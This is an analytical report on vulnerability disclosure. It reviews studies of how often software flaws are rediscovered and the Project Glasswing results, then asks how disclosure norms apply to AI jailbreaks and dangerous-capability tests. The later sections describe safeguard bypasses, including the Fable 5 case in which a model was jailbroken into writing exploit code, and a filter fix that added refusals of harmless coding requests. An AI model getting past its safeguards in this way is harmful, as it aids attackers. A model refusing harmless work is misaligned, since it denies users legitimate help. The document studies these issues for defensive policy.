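He also doubted Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in random order. Finders use similar tools, and when somebody discovers a new type of flaw, others look for it in the same popular products. Finders can also turn their attention to a new kind of target. For example, between August and October 2004, people published 22 flaws in graphics libraries, the components that programs use to open image files.

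### A secret collection of 207 exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) analyzes records of 207 exploits that a private research group collected from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and her colleague Andy Bogart, of the research institute RAND, treated the group as a stand-in for a government that stockpiles flaws. At the end of each year, they counted how many of the group's secret flaws had become public, removed those and carried the rest forward. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.7% of the secret flaws. The median for 90-day periods was 0.87%, and the total over all 14 years was 40%.

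The method probably makes the yearly figure too low. A flaw that the group found in December counted towards that year's total, although outsiders had had only a few weeks to find it. Taking the median also gives less weight to years in which many flaws became public at once. Ablon's other results suggest a higher risk. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and the average life of a flaw was 6.9 years. If the risk is constant, that average means a 13.5% chance of becoming public each year, more than twice the 5.7%. Some flaws may have become public for reasons other than rediscovery, so the true rate of rediscovery is probably between 5.7% and 13.5%.

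A more basic problem is that the study compares one secret collection with public knowledge. If a rival spy agency had used one of the flaws for years without anyone noticing, the flaw would count as undiscovered. Ablon acknowledged that comparing several secret collections would have been better.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the US National Security Agency, giving outsiders their closest look at a real arsenal. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) report in *Taking Stock* that somebody else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from this.

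### Browsers and phones

Herr and colleagues applied Ozment's method to far more data. They examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four open-source products and found that at least two parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The share was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, it was only two of 57 flaws, but this count relies on incomplete records, which credit a single finder for the Heartbleed flaw even though two teams found it within days of each other in 2014.

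An earlier version of the paper gave higher figures. It counted some Chrome flaws as rediscoveries when the same person, or Google's automated testing system, had reported them twice. Removing such cases lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. The corrected count still includes flaws that both Google's system and an outsider found. That is reasonable, since attackers can use similar tools, but it means Google itself was sometimes the second finder.

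These rates are much higher than RAND's, partly because the flaws are different. RAND's group wanted flaws it could use in secret for a long time, so it had reason to prefer ones that others were unlikely to find. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finders, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down. Many people also search the products in *Taking Stock* for flaws, because the products are popular and have public source code.

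None of these studies counts attackers directly. Ozment, like Herr and colleagues, counted people who report flaws to vendors. Attackers would have no use for some of those flaws, but they can also go on searching after a researcher has stopped, and nobody records what they find.

### From a yearly rate to 30 or 90 days

A finder choosing a deadline needs to know how likely someone else is to find the flaw within weeks. If 5.7% of flaws are rediscovered each year and the risk is the same every day, 94.3% remain undiscovered by anyone else after a year, and the fraction after d days is 0.943^(d/365). The risk of rediscovery is then 0.5% over 30 days and 1.4% over 90. The table shows the same calculation for Chrome and Android alongside what the researchers measured.

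| Study | Flaws | Rate used | 30 days, calculated | One month, measured | 90 days, calculated | Three months, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon | Secret collection | 5.7% | 0.5% | not given | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 10.8% | 0.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 21.9% | 2.0% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

For Chrome and Android, the calculation gives a first-month risk about a seventh as high as the measured one. The figures that Herr and colleagues describe as yearly rates, 10.8% and 21.9%, are actually the shares of flaws that somebody reported again at any time before the patch came out. Most of those second reports came early, perhaps because a new tool or conference talk that leads one person to a flaw may lead another to it in the same month.

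The counting method partly explains the timing. Only ten of Chrome's 195 second reports came more than six months after the first, but by then Google had presumably patched most of the flaws, so nobody had a reason to report them again. Patching can't explain the high figure for the first month. If anything, that figure is too low, because Google will have patched some flaws within weeks.

On these figures, a 30-day deadline is too late to prevent most of the rediscoveries in a flaw's first three months. About 7 in 100 Chrome flaws had a second finder within a month, and fewer than 3 more gained one over the next two months. Even if Google had patched every flaw by day 30, it would have avoided only about a quarter of these rediscoveries. For Android the share is just under a third. A vendor that wants to avoid most of them has to write patches within days.

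The longer a flaw is kept secret, the more likely it is that somebody else has found it. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, that chance passes 50% after about 12 years. At 13.5%, it passes 50% after about five years and 80% after about 11. In Rescorla's calculation, reporting a flaw became worthwhile at a 50% or 80% chance of rediscovery, depending on how much damage secret attacks do. His advice to keep quiet therefore suits software that people will replace in three years much better than software they will still be using in fifteen.

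### Do finders use up the supply?

If finders are gradually using up a program's flaws, each fix leaves attackers with less to find, and people searching the same program should find the same flaws more often. Rescorla had seen no reliable sign of this. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) tested for it in OpenBSD, whose developers take security unusually seriously and publish every change to the code. If OpenBSD showed no decline, other systems were unlikely to show one.

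Ozment and Schechter traced 140 flaws that people found between May 1998 and November 2005 to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 had been in the code since the start of the study. People found 39 of these old flaws in the first two and a half years, 33 in the next two and a half, and 15 in the last. They call the statistical evidence for a decline strong, but the decline was slow. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to turn up.

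Nobody recorded how many people were searching or how hard, so the decline may have occurred because finders lost interest in old code. When an outside supplier sent a batch of fixes without details, Ozment and Schechter had to count it as one flaw, which could also exaggerate the decline.

People can easily overestimate how quickly the supply of flaws is running out. In 2005, Ozment fitted statistical models to 39 flaws found by May 2000 in a slightly earlier version of OpenBSD. Of the two models that fitted best, one predicted that about 4 flaws remained and the other about 11. The later study, which drew on more databases, includes 60 old flaws that people found from mid-2000 onwards.

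New code also brings new flaws, and 53 of the 140 entered the code after the study began. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became more secure over time, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

This is a problem for Rescorla's argument, because the supply of flaws in at least one well-maintained system was not endless. But at OpenBSD's pace, fixing one flaw did little to reduce an attacker's choices that year, and the benefit came from years of finding and fixing flaws.

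### More searchers with the same tools

Silvanovich and Anthropic shortened their deadlines because of a rise in rediscovery, but neither gave a rate for that rise. Silvanovich wrote that a flaw reported now poses a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported a year earlier. Anthropic wrote that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

A better search tool does not necessarily lead to more rediscovery. Suppose a program has 1,000 findable flaws, all equally hard to find, and two searchers each find 100 of them. On average, they will have 10 in common, or 10% of what each found. If AI helps each of them find 300 of the same 1,000, the overlap rises to 30%. But if AI also makes another 2,000 flaws findable, each finds 300 out of 3,000 and the overlap is 10% again.

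The number of searchers probably matters more. If 20 other people each find a random tenth of the flaws, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them finds a particular flaw. AI models let many people search who couldn't before, and people who give the same model the same code will tend to find the same flaws. This makes Silvanovich's and Anthropic's claim plausible even if AI is also uncovering many new flaws.

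Calif and Wiz found the same PHP flaw. OpenAI's tool for finding flaws flagged code matching four of the six flaws that the maintainers of dnsmasq, a widely used network program, later fixed in one release. These cases can't be used to estimate how often separate teams find the same flaw, because people write about coincidences that are striking. The companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many of their reports were duplicates and how long after the first report they arrived.

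### Project Glasswing

Rediscovery can also help defenders, who may find flaws before attackers do. Mosk studied a case in which some defenders got a much better tool first. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. IBM joined in May, bringing the group to 13. Mosk mainly compared them with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's terms barred Chinese companies from using any of its models. He measured how much each group's disclosures changed after the launch and attributed the difference between the two changes to the model.

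Over the six months after the launch, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms. Disclosures of flaws that could do a lot of damage rose about two and a half times, so the model was not just finding trivial mistakes. When Mosk repeated the analysis with an invented launch date a year earlier, he found no effect. The average number of published flaws that each firm's own staff had found rose from about 4 a month before the launch to 32 a month afterwards.

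The size of the increase depends a good deal on the comparison.

| Comparison | Rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms | about 120% |
| Chinese firms, with more weight on firms that disclose many flaws | about 210% |
| Chinese firms, treating access to Anthropic's public models separately | about 60% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | about 40% |

The third figure may be too low, because some partners were already using Mythos in March and the calculation counts that month under the public models. The last covers only April and May, because in June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, which may have included some of the 26. All four figures point to an increase, but "more than doubled" applies only to the comparison with Chinese firms.

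Access to Mythos also can't explain all of the increase in the raw counts. Outside researchers, who did not have the model, found about two fifths of the additional flaws in the Glasswing firms' products. Many of these researchers were newcomers who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024.

Vendors did not become slower at fixing flaws. Mosk's results, based on Zero Day Initiative reports, rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors also passed on fixes as quickly as before, usually within a day. But these measures cover only fixed and disclosed flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month. A large backlog of unfixed flaws could be building up without affecting his figures.

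### A smaller share of a larger number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days, whose share dropped by about 70%.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall this much even if they exploit the same number of flaws. Suppose firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, or 1.4%. If firms then disclose 2,200 and attackers again exploit 14, the share is 0.64%, a fall of 55%. More than doubling disclosures would therefore alone account for most of the fall.

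Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk attributes the lower share of flaws exploited to dilution and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established." His estimates rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall.

He could test the number only against the 26 non-Chinese firms, because too few exploited Chinese flaws came to light in time. In the main period, only eight Chinese flaws had evidence of attacks within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Chinese products seem to be attacked about as often in the long run as most other firms' products, but evidence of the attacks takes a median of 175 days to appear. Relative to the non-Chinese firms, the share of flaws exploited within three months also fell by about two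 thirds, but the fall in the share exploited within one month was too small to distinguish from chance.

The drop in the share of zero-days is even easier to misread. Many zero-days become public because somebody catches an attack in progress, but the flaws a company finds by searching its own code almost by definition do not. Adding thousands of those flaws will lower the share of zero-days even if attackers keep finding as many as ever. If defenders were finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should fall, and so far it has not. It may be too early to tell, since the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month and attackers had probably prepared most of the recent ones before April.

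### Flaws that attackers were not using

Attackers apparently were not using most of the extra flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed. Defenders may have found these flaws only a few months before attackers would have, or attackers might not have found them for years, as Rescorla would have expected. Mosk's data can't show which is true, because nobody can observe when an attacker would have found a flaw that is now fixed.

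He offers one hint that different searchers were looking for the same flaws. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than would otherwise have been expected. The firms may have found those flaws first. But the researchers also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' code, so they may have moved to code where they had less competition. Part of the decline may also have begun before the launch.

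Rescorla's other premise, that announcing a flaw brings a wave of attacks, does not fit the results very well either. The Glasswing firms announced far more flaws, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Yet Mosk found no increase in the number exploited after disclosure. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited time and choose the most profitable flaws available. If so, disclosing another thousand flaws may add little to the danger, at least until attackers have better tools.

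That could change quickly, since attackers did not have Mythos during the study. For most flaws, the data also cover no more than three months after publication, and they don't include whether users installed the patches. A company that has fallen behind on updates now has more published flaws on its machines, and attackers could start exploiting them next year.

Anthropic also did not choose the firms at random. They are among the world's largest software producers, and most have security teams that can check a model's findings and write fixes. A small vendor with the same model might find just as many flaws but be unable to deal with them. The Chinese firms were mostly much smaller and worked under stricter national disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules or their effects had changed around the launch.

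The result isn't evidence for full disclosure. Project Glasswing changed how well some firms could search for flaws, not how soon finders published them. The firms could fix the flaws they found with the model before announcing them. To test full disclosure, Mosk would have had to compare flaws published before a patch with similar flaws published after one, but his main measure counts both the same way. A Windows flaw adds one to Microsoft's total whether a researcher publishes it unpatched or a Microsoft engineer finds it, fixes it and announces it with the patch.

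## Does the evidence apply to AI jailbreaks and safeguard weaknesses?

AI companies try to stop their models from helping with things like weapons and cyberattacks by training them to refuse and by filtering requests and answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. Someone who discovers one has to decide whom to tell and when, as the finder of a software flaw does. People on every side of that question borrow arguments from the software dispute.

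### How people disclose jailbreaks now

Academic researchers began privately notifying AI companies of jailbreaks early on. For *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of why safety training fails, the researchers sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic. They left the exact prompts for their strongest attacks out of the paper.

Some companies pay for jailbreaks on condition that the finder keeps quiet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, defined as a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biology questions it should refuse. OpenAI vets applicants, and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers all their prompts, answers, findings and messages. OpenAI (2026) has since doubled the reward.

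*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a similar Anthropic programme covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants need Anthropic's permission to discuss jailbreaks, even those it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, so both would benefit from better terms.

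In summer 2026 Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can report without signing an NDA, publish after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google's users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but the form has no place to explain the method.

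Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, checked 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, partly blame confusion about where to report flaws for the many jailbreaks that people post on social media. Finders can also report to the CERT Coordination Center, whose *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes jailbreaks that worked on several companies' products.

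### What each side says

People who favour secrecy think of a jailbreak as a ready-made tool. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, and one of its four scores measures how easily attackers can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the maximum on this score, and one that a trusted finder keeps confidential can get zero. The other three scores measure how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how little effort it takes to use. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even if nothing else about it changes. Anthropic also plans to respond to jailbreaks according to their severity, which gives an impatient finder a reason to publish, though the company surely did not intend that.

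Those who publish jailbreaks say that people need to know how safeguards fail. *Jailbroken* called open discussion of weaknesses a step towards safer models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who don't recommend posting jailbreaks, say that some finders want attention or revenge and others want to force a quick fix. A finder who refuses to sign an NDA often has nowhere else to report the flaw. One potential bounty hunter wrote online that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask."

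Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute (AISI) support coordinated disclosure and set out their approach in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they think bounties could strengthen AI safeguards the way disclosure makes ordinary software more secure.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, limits the embargo to 60 days for the most serious safeguard weaknesses in public systems. Transluce will wait longer if the developer is making an honest effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an embargo, after which finders could describe their work in general terms but not publish full prompts or harmful answers. Culp wanted much the same for software in 2001.

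### Proposals for shared reporting

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes an AI equivalent of the system behind CVE numbers. It starts from the problem that everybody expects AI models to make mistakes. For example, a report of one spam message that got past an email filter is almost useless to the vendor, but a report of an easy way to get any message past it is important.

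Cattell and colleagues want developers to document what each model is for and what it should not do. They would define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside those limits. Software would check that each report is reproducible, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Without a panel, a finder could present a few alarming mistakes as a pattern, and a vendor could dismiss a real pattern as normal error.

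Other proposals aim to get each report to everyone who needs it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres that companies and agencies could subscribe to, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama models. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The systems' forms had 7 to 53 questions, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, but these include OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels for ordinary security flaws, which have looser terms than the two companies' biology bounties.

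Their own system, FLARE-AI, builds on a broader proposal that Longpre and others published in 2025. FLARE-AI has six required questions and can send one report to many developers, coordinators and databases at once. The finder chooses the recipients, and by default the system keeps no copy. Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose going further with a central clearing house that would grade jailbreaks, tell all affected developers and governments about them under an embargo, and publish figures on how long fixes take. But a store of unfixed jailbreaks would attract attackers, and Levy's complaint that attackers could buy their way into CERT's early-warning alliance would apply here too.

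### Shevlane and Dafoe's warning

Most of these proposals take software security as their model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers not to rely on it. They were writing after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from the software debate, saying that attackers would build their own models anyway, that defenders needed to study the technology, and that obscurity did not work. One of two students who replicated GPT-2 objected that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them, while OpenAI was waiting several.

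Shevlane and Dafoe listed the factors that decide whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway, from their own work or from each other, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Publication most helps attackers who can apply an idea but could not have discovered it. Defenders gain if the information is new to them, if they can use it, and if it gets more people working on a solution. An effective solution must also exist and be easy enough to spread. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore that excuse and ask what each researcher would want the whole field to do.

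These factors favour publishing software flaws, because vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and updates can spread automatically. Attackers may well also find the flaw on their own. But AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice. Software might detect the fake, but attackers can train their systems to evade detection, and monitoring everyone's calls would be costly and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does.

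They were too optimistic about how well software flaws get fixed. IBM's patches for the CDE flaw did not work, and organisations often take months to install patches that do. They were also writing about research that gives people new abilities, whereas a jailbreak is a weakness in a company's product that the company may be able to address. A jailbreak could therefore resemble a software flaw more than GPT-2 did on several of their factors.

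### Can the developer fix it?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

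Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Katie Moussouris, who had built Microsoft's first bounty programme, had read Amazon's paper and written in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique in nearly all cases, but the extra refusals are the kind of drawback she predicted.

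A software patch normally leaves the program as useful as before, and in Arora's model of deadlines the vendor pays for it once. A stricter filter makes an AI system less useful to honest users for as long as it runs. Pressure on the developer usually helps in Arora's model, but with AI it can therefore produce a fix that isn't worth having. In Anthropic's own tests, eight other AI models, some of them much less capable, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5, so blocking it in Fable 5 cannot have protected many people.

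Project Zero has published figures on more than 2,000 reports of software flaws, but nobody has a comparable record for jailbreaks. The cases below come from Anthropic, the law firm Burges Salmon, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

| Who found the problem | Developer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | OpenAI | Fixes within one business day |
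| Amazon | Anthropic | New filter within 18 days of the export controls |
| Barton-Cooper | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | An automated reply |
| A researcher working with CERT/CC staff | Anthropic | Marked "resolved", but the same prompts later worked |

The fastest fix is the least relevant because it dealt with something much closer to an ordinary software flaw. CAISI had found flaws that let an attacker take over a user's session with an AI agent. During Anthropic's 18 days, its newest model was offline and the government was waiting. Barton-Cooper had sent xAI evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

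The researcher in the last row says he tried one of his jailbreaks again a few days before Anthropic's stock-market launch. That jailbreak has the same name as one of the two in CERT/CC's note of April 2025. If they are the same, it was still working about a year and a half after publication. This is one man's account of one jailbreak, and nobody seems to have measured how long published jailbreaks typically work on current models.

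No one has compared how fast developers fix published and unpublished jailbreaks either, so AI has no equivalent of the estimate that publication brought software patches 35 days sooner. Developers may have an unusual reason to ignore private reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a danger could later help people sue the company. Publication would make a report harder to ignore. But Anthropic hurried because of pressure from a government that had learned of an unpublished report, so publication isn't always necessary.

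### Does the fix close the whole class?

A correct software patch removes the mistake, so the exploit stops working, but repeated attempts can get past a filter that works 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The real risk with Fable 5 should be lower, because Anthropic found that the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker, and a developer can watch for people who keep trying.

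Attackers can also look for a different jailbreak. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each side may be right about some jailbreaks. Anthropic's severity scale lets the company raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time.

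Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) says that AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, though finding a universal jailbreak was taking more effort than before. This increase in effort is the closest parallel to Ozment and Schechter's finding that the old flaws in OpenBSD were slowly running out. It is weaker evidence, since safeguards can become harder to break because developers add new ones, even if the supply of jailbreaks isn't running out.

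### Copies the developer cannot reach

Many models run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. When the developer changes a filter on one of these hosted models, it can protect every copy at once. This removes the patch gap and most of the danger from users who are slow to update. The developer also doesn't have to publish the fix, so attackers can't work out the jailbreak by comparing two versions, as they do with software patches.

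This reverses Rescorla's argument against reporting flaws, which depended on a large wave of attacks after disclosure. Suppose private misuse of a jailbreak on a hosted model would do five times as much damage as misuse after disclosure. By his formula, reporting is worthwhile if attackers have more than a 17% chance of finding the jailbreak themselves, compared with 80% in his software example. If the developer fixes the jailbreak without anyone publishing it, later misuse is close to zero, so reporting is worthwhile even if attackers have only a small chance of finding it.

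This convenience leaves outsiders unable to check the developer's fixes. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model usually can't see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. A finder who sees the same problem again months later may not know whether the old fix failed or a new model never had it.

By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't recall the copies. It can release a better-protected version, but somebody who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one. Sun's customers wanted the patch for the CDE flaw because the flaw put them in danger, so we can't use studies of how fast such customers install patches to predict what a misuser will do.

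A deadline also serves no purpose if nothing can change by day 60. Transluce may therefore withhold dangerous details about open-weight models that nobody can patch. A private report still helps the developer build its next model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, warns that organisations that receive flaw reports must now account for modified copies that nobody controls. It cites a US government evaluation that put one Chinese open-weight model about eight months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, so these copies can be quite capable.

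### One jailbreak, several companies

The CDE flaw affected several vendors because they had all built on the same code. A jailbreak can work even on models that competing companies trained separately, as CERT/CC's two jailbreaks did. A guest on the CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) described jailbreaks that were found on small open-weight models and then worked on leading ones.

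The lesson from Caldera's early notice therefore matters more for AI than for most software. If one developer fixes a jailbreak and the finder publishes it, users of every other affected model can try it that day. The finder has to either wait for the slowest company to fix it or accept that risk. Cavusoglu's model suggests that no single deadline suits several vendors.

Current practice makes coordination harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that bounty participants can't be sure whether their NDA lets them warn a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share this information, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members share.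 Companies that don't belong to the forum, or that have no reporting address, may hear about a jailbreak only when it becomes public.

### Finding another way in

In the software studies, about 6% to 22% of flaws had a second finder, depending on the product and on how long the researchers counted. Nobody has published a similar rate for jailbreaks. Such a rate also wouldn't show whether an attacker could get the same help from the model with a different jailbreak, which is the most important question.

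In a simple invented example, an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each universal jailbreak that exists for a model.

| Universal jailbreaks that exist | Chance of finding at least one | After the developer fixes one | If somebody publishes one that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 100% |

Publishing or fixing one jailbreak makes little difference for the model with 100. For the model with three, publishing one takes this attacker from a small chance of success to certainty. Secrecy is therefore most useful for the models with the best safeguards.

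Both kinds of model seem to exist. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 as of 30 June, but the public had been able to use the model for only about three days.

The example involves a single attacker with some skill. An attacker with no skill might have almost no chance of finding any of the 100, so a published prompt would help them a great deal. Ranum called such people script kiddies, and Shevlane and Dafoe expected them to gain from ready-to-use tools.

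Jailbreaks are also harder to publish in stages. Someone who finds a software flaw can announce that it exists, describe it later, and never release the exploit. With a jailbreak, the prompt is the exploit, and a good description may be enough for a reader to write a new prompt. The evidence that releasing exploit code leads to earlier attacks is weak even for software, and nobody has tested how much it helps to publish the idea behind a jailbreak but withhold the prompt.

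### Misuse that outsiders cannot see

Researchers could study attacks on software by setting up decoy machines or looking through the records of companies and antivirus programs. Only the developer can count misuse of a hosted model, because the conversations are on its servers, and misuse of a downloaded model may leave no record at all.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) comes closest to a history of which jailbreaks people used. It draws on a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers created daily samples by assuming that people choose jailbreaks in proportion to their votes. In these samples, particular prompts came to dominate, then gave way to others. The results show which prompts were popular on the site, but not how many people used them or what they did with the answers.

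Some accounts describe real misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram was training members to use jailbreaks for help with weapons and planning attacks. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that cybercriminals were testing and spreading a way around Claude's restrictions and that one hacker had turned it into a paid service. Neither account traces the misuse to something a researcher published. Criminals may have used published jailbreaks, but they also find and sell their own.

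Nobody appears to have measured how misuse changes after a jailbreak becomes public. Attacks on software flaws surge after disclosure, so a similar surge is plausible for jailbreaks, especially since copying a prompt takes even less skill than running exploit code. But the size of the surge in software depended on users who had not patched, and a hosted model has no such users. Developers could check for a surge by using their own records to count attempts at a particular jailbreak in the weeks before and after its publication.

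### Who gains from a warning

One of the best arguments for full disclosure of software flaws mostly fails for AI jailbreaks. Littlefield wanted to hear about software flaws because he could switch off the faulty program. If a jailbroken model helps somebody build a weapon, the people in danger may never have used the model, and they have nothing to switch off. Knowing about the jailbreak won't protect them, though they can ask the developer or the government to act.

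In Arora's model, a vendor hurries to fix a flaw because it bears part of its customers' losses. Most victims of a jailbreak are not the developer's customers, so the developer probably bears a smaller part of the losses and has less reason to hurry, unless courts or governments make it pay. Switching off Fable 5 for almost three weeks was presumably expensive for Anthropic, but few jailbreaks lead to that kind of response.

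A warning about a safeguard weakness is useful to companies that have built products on the model, which can add their own filters, to other developers, who can test their models, and to governments, which can prepare. All of them can be warned privately, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to make exceptions for governments and other affected developers. The two also want published statistics on how often safeguards fail and how long fixes take, which would let voters and customers judge a company without giving attackers a working prompt.

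The software argument fits better when the user is at risk. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to suicidal users, a family that reads about it can switch to another product the same day. Transluce has separate rules for what it calls behavioural flaws, such as a model that manipulates people or handles mental-health problems badly. It decides case by case whether to tell the developer first, considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether publicity would help people choose safer products without giving malicious people much help.

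## Does the evidence apply to tests of dangerous AI capabilities?

Before a new AI model comes out, its developer, and sometimes a government, tests whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into a company's network or help somebody handle a deadly virus. The testers then decide how much of the results to publish. The arguments on both sides sound a lot like those about publishing software flaws.

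A vendor can correct a security flaw, but a patch usually can't remove a dangerous capability found in an AI model. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview to write exploits. As Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model much better at fixing flaws. Removing the ability to write exploits would probably make the model worse at programming.

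We therefore can't ask whether publication speeds up the patch. The closest questions are whether publication changes who gets the model, how good the safeguards are, and how well everyone else prepares. The evidence on these effects is limited to a few cases, with no study like Arora's study of vendors.

### Four levels of detail

Testers can publish only a headline result, such as a success rate. They can also describe the tasks, explain the methods they used to draw out the model's dangerous abilities, or release its full outputs, which may include working exploits or laboratory instructions.

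| What testers publish | What a checker gains | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | A way to compare models and follow trends | Knowledge that the ability exists and which model has it |
| Task descriptions | A way to judge whether the test resembles real misuse | Some idea of what to try |
| Methods | A way to repeat the test and see whether the testers tried hard enough | Advice on getting the same help from the model |
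| Full outputs | Proof of each success | The exploit or the instructions |

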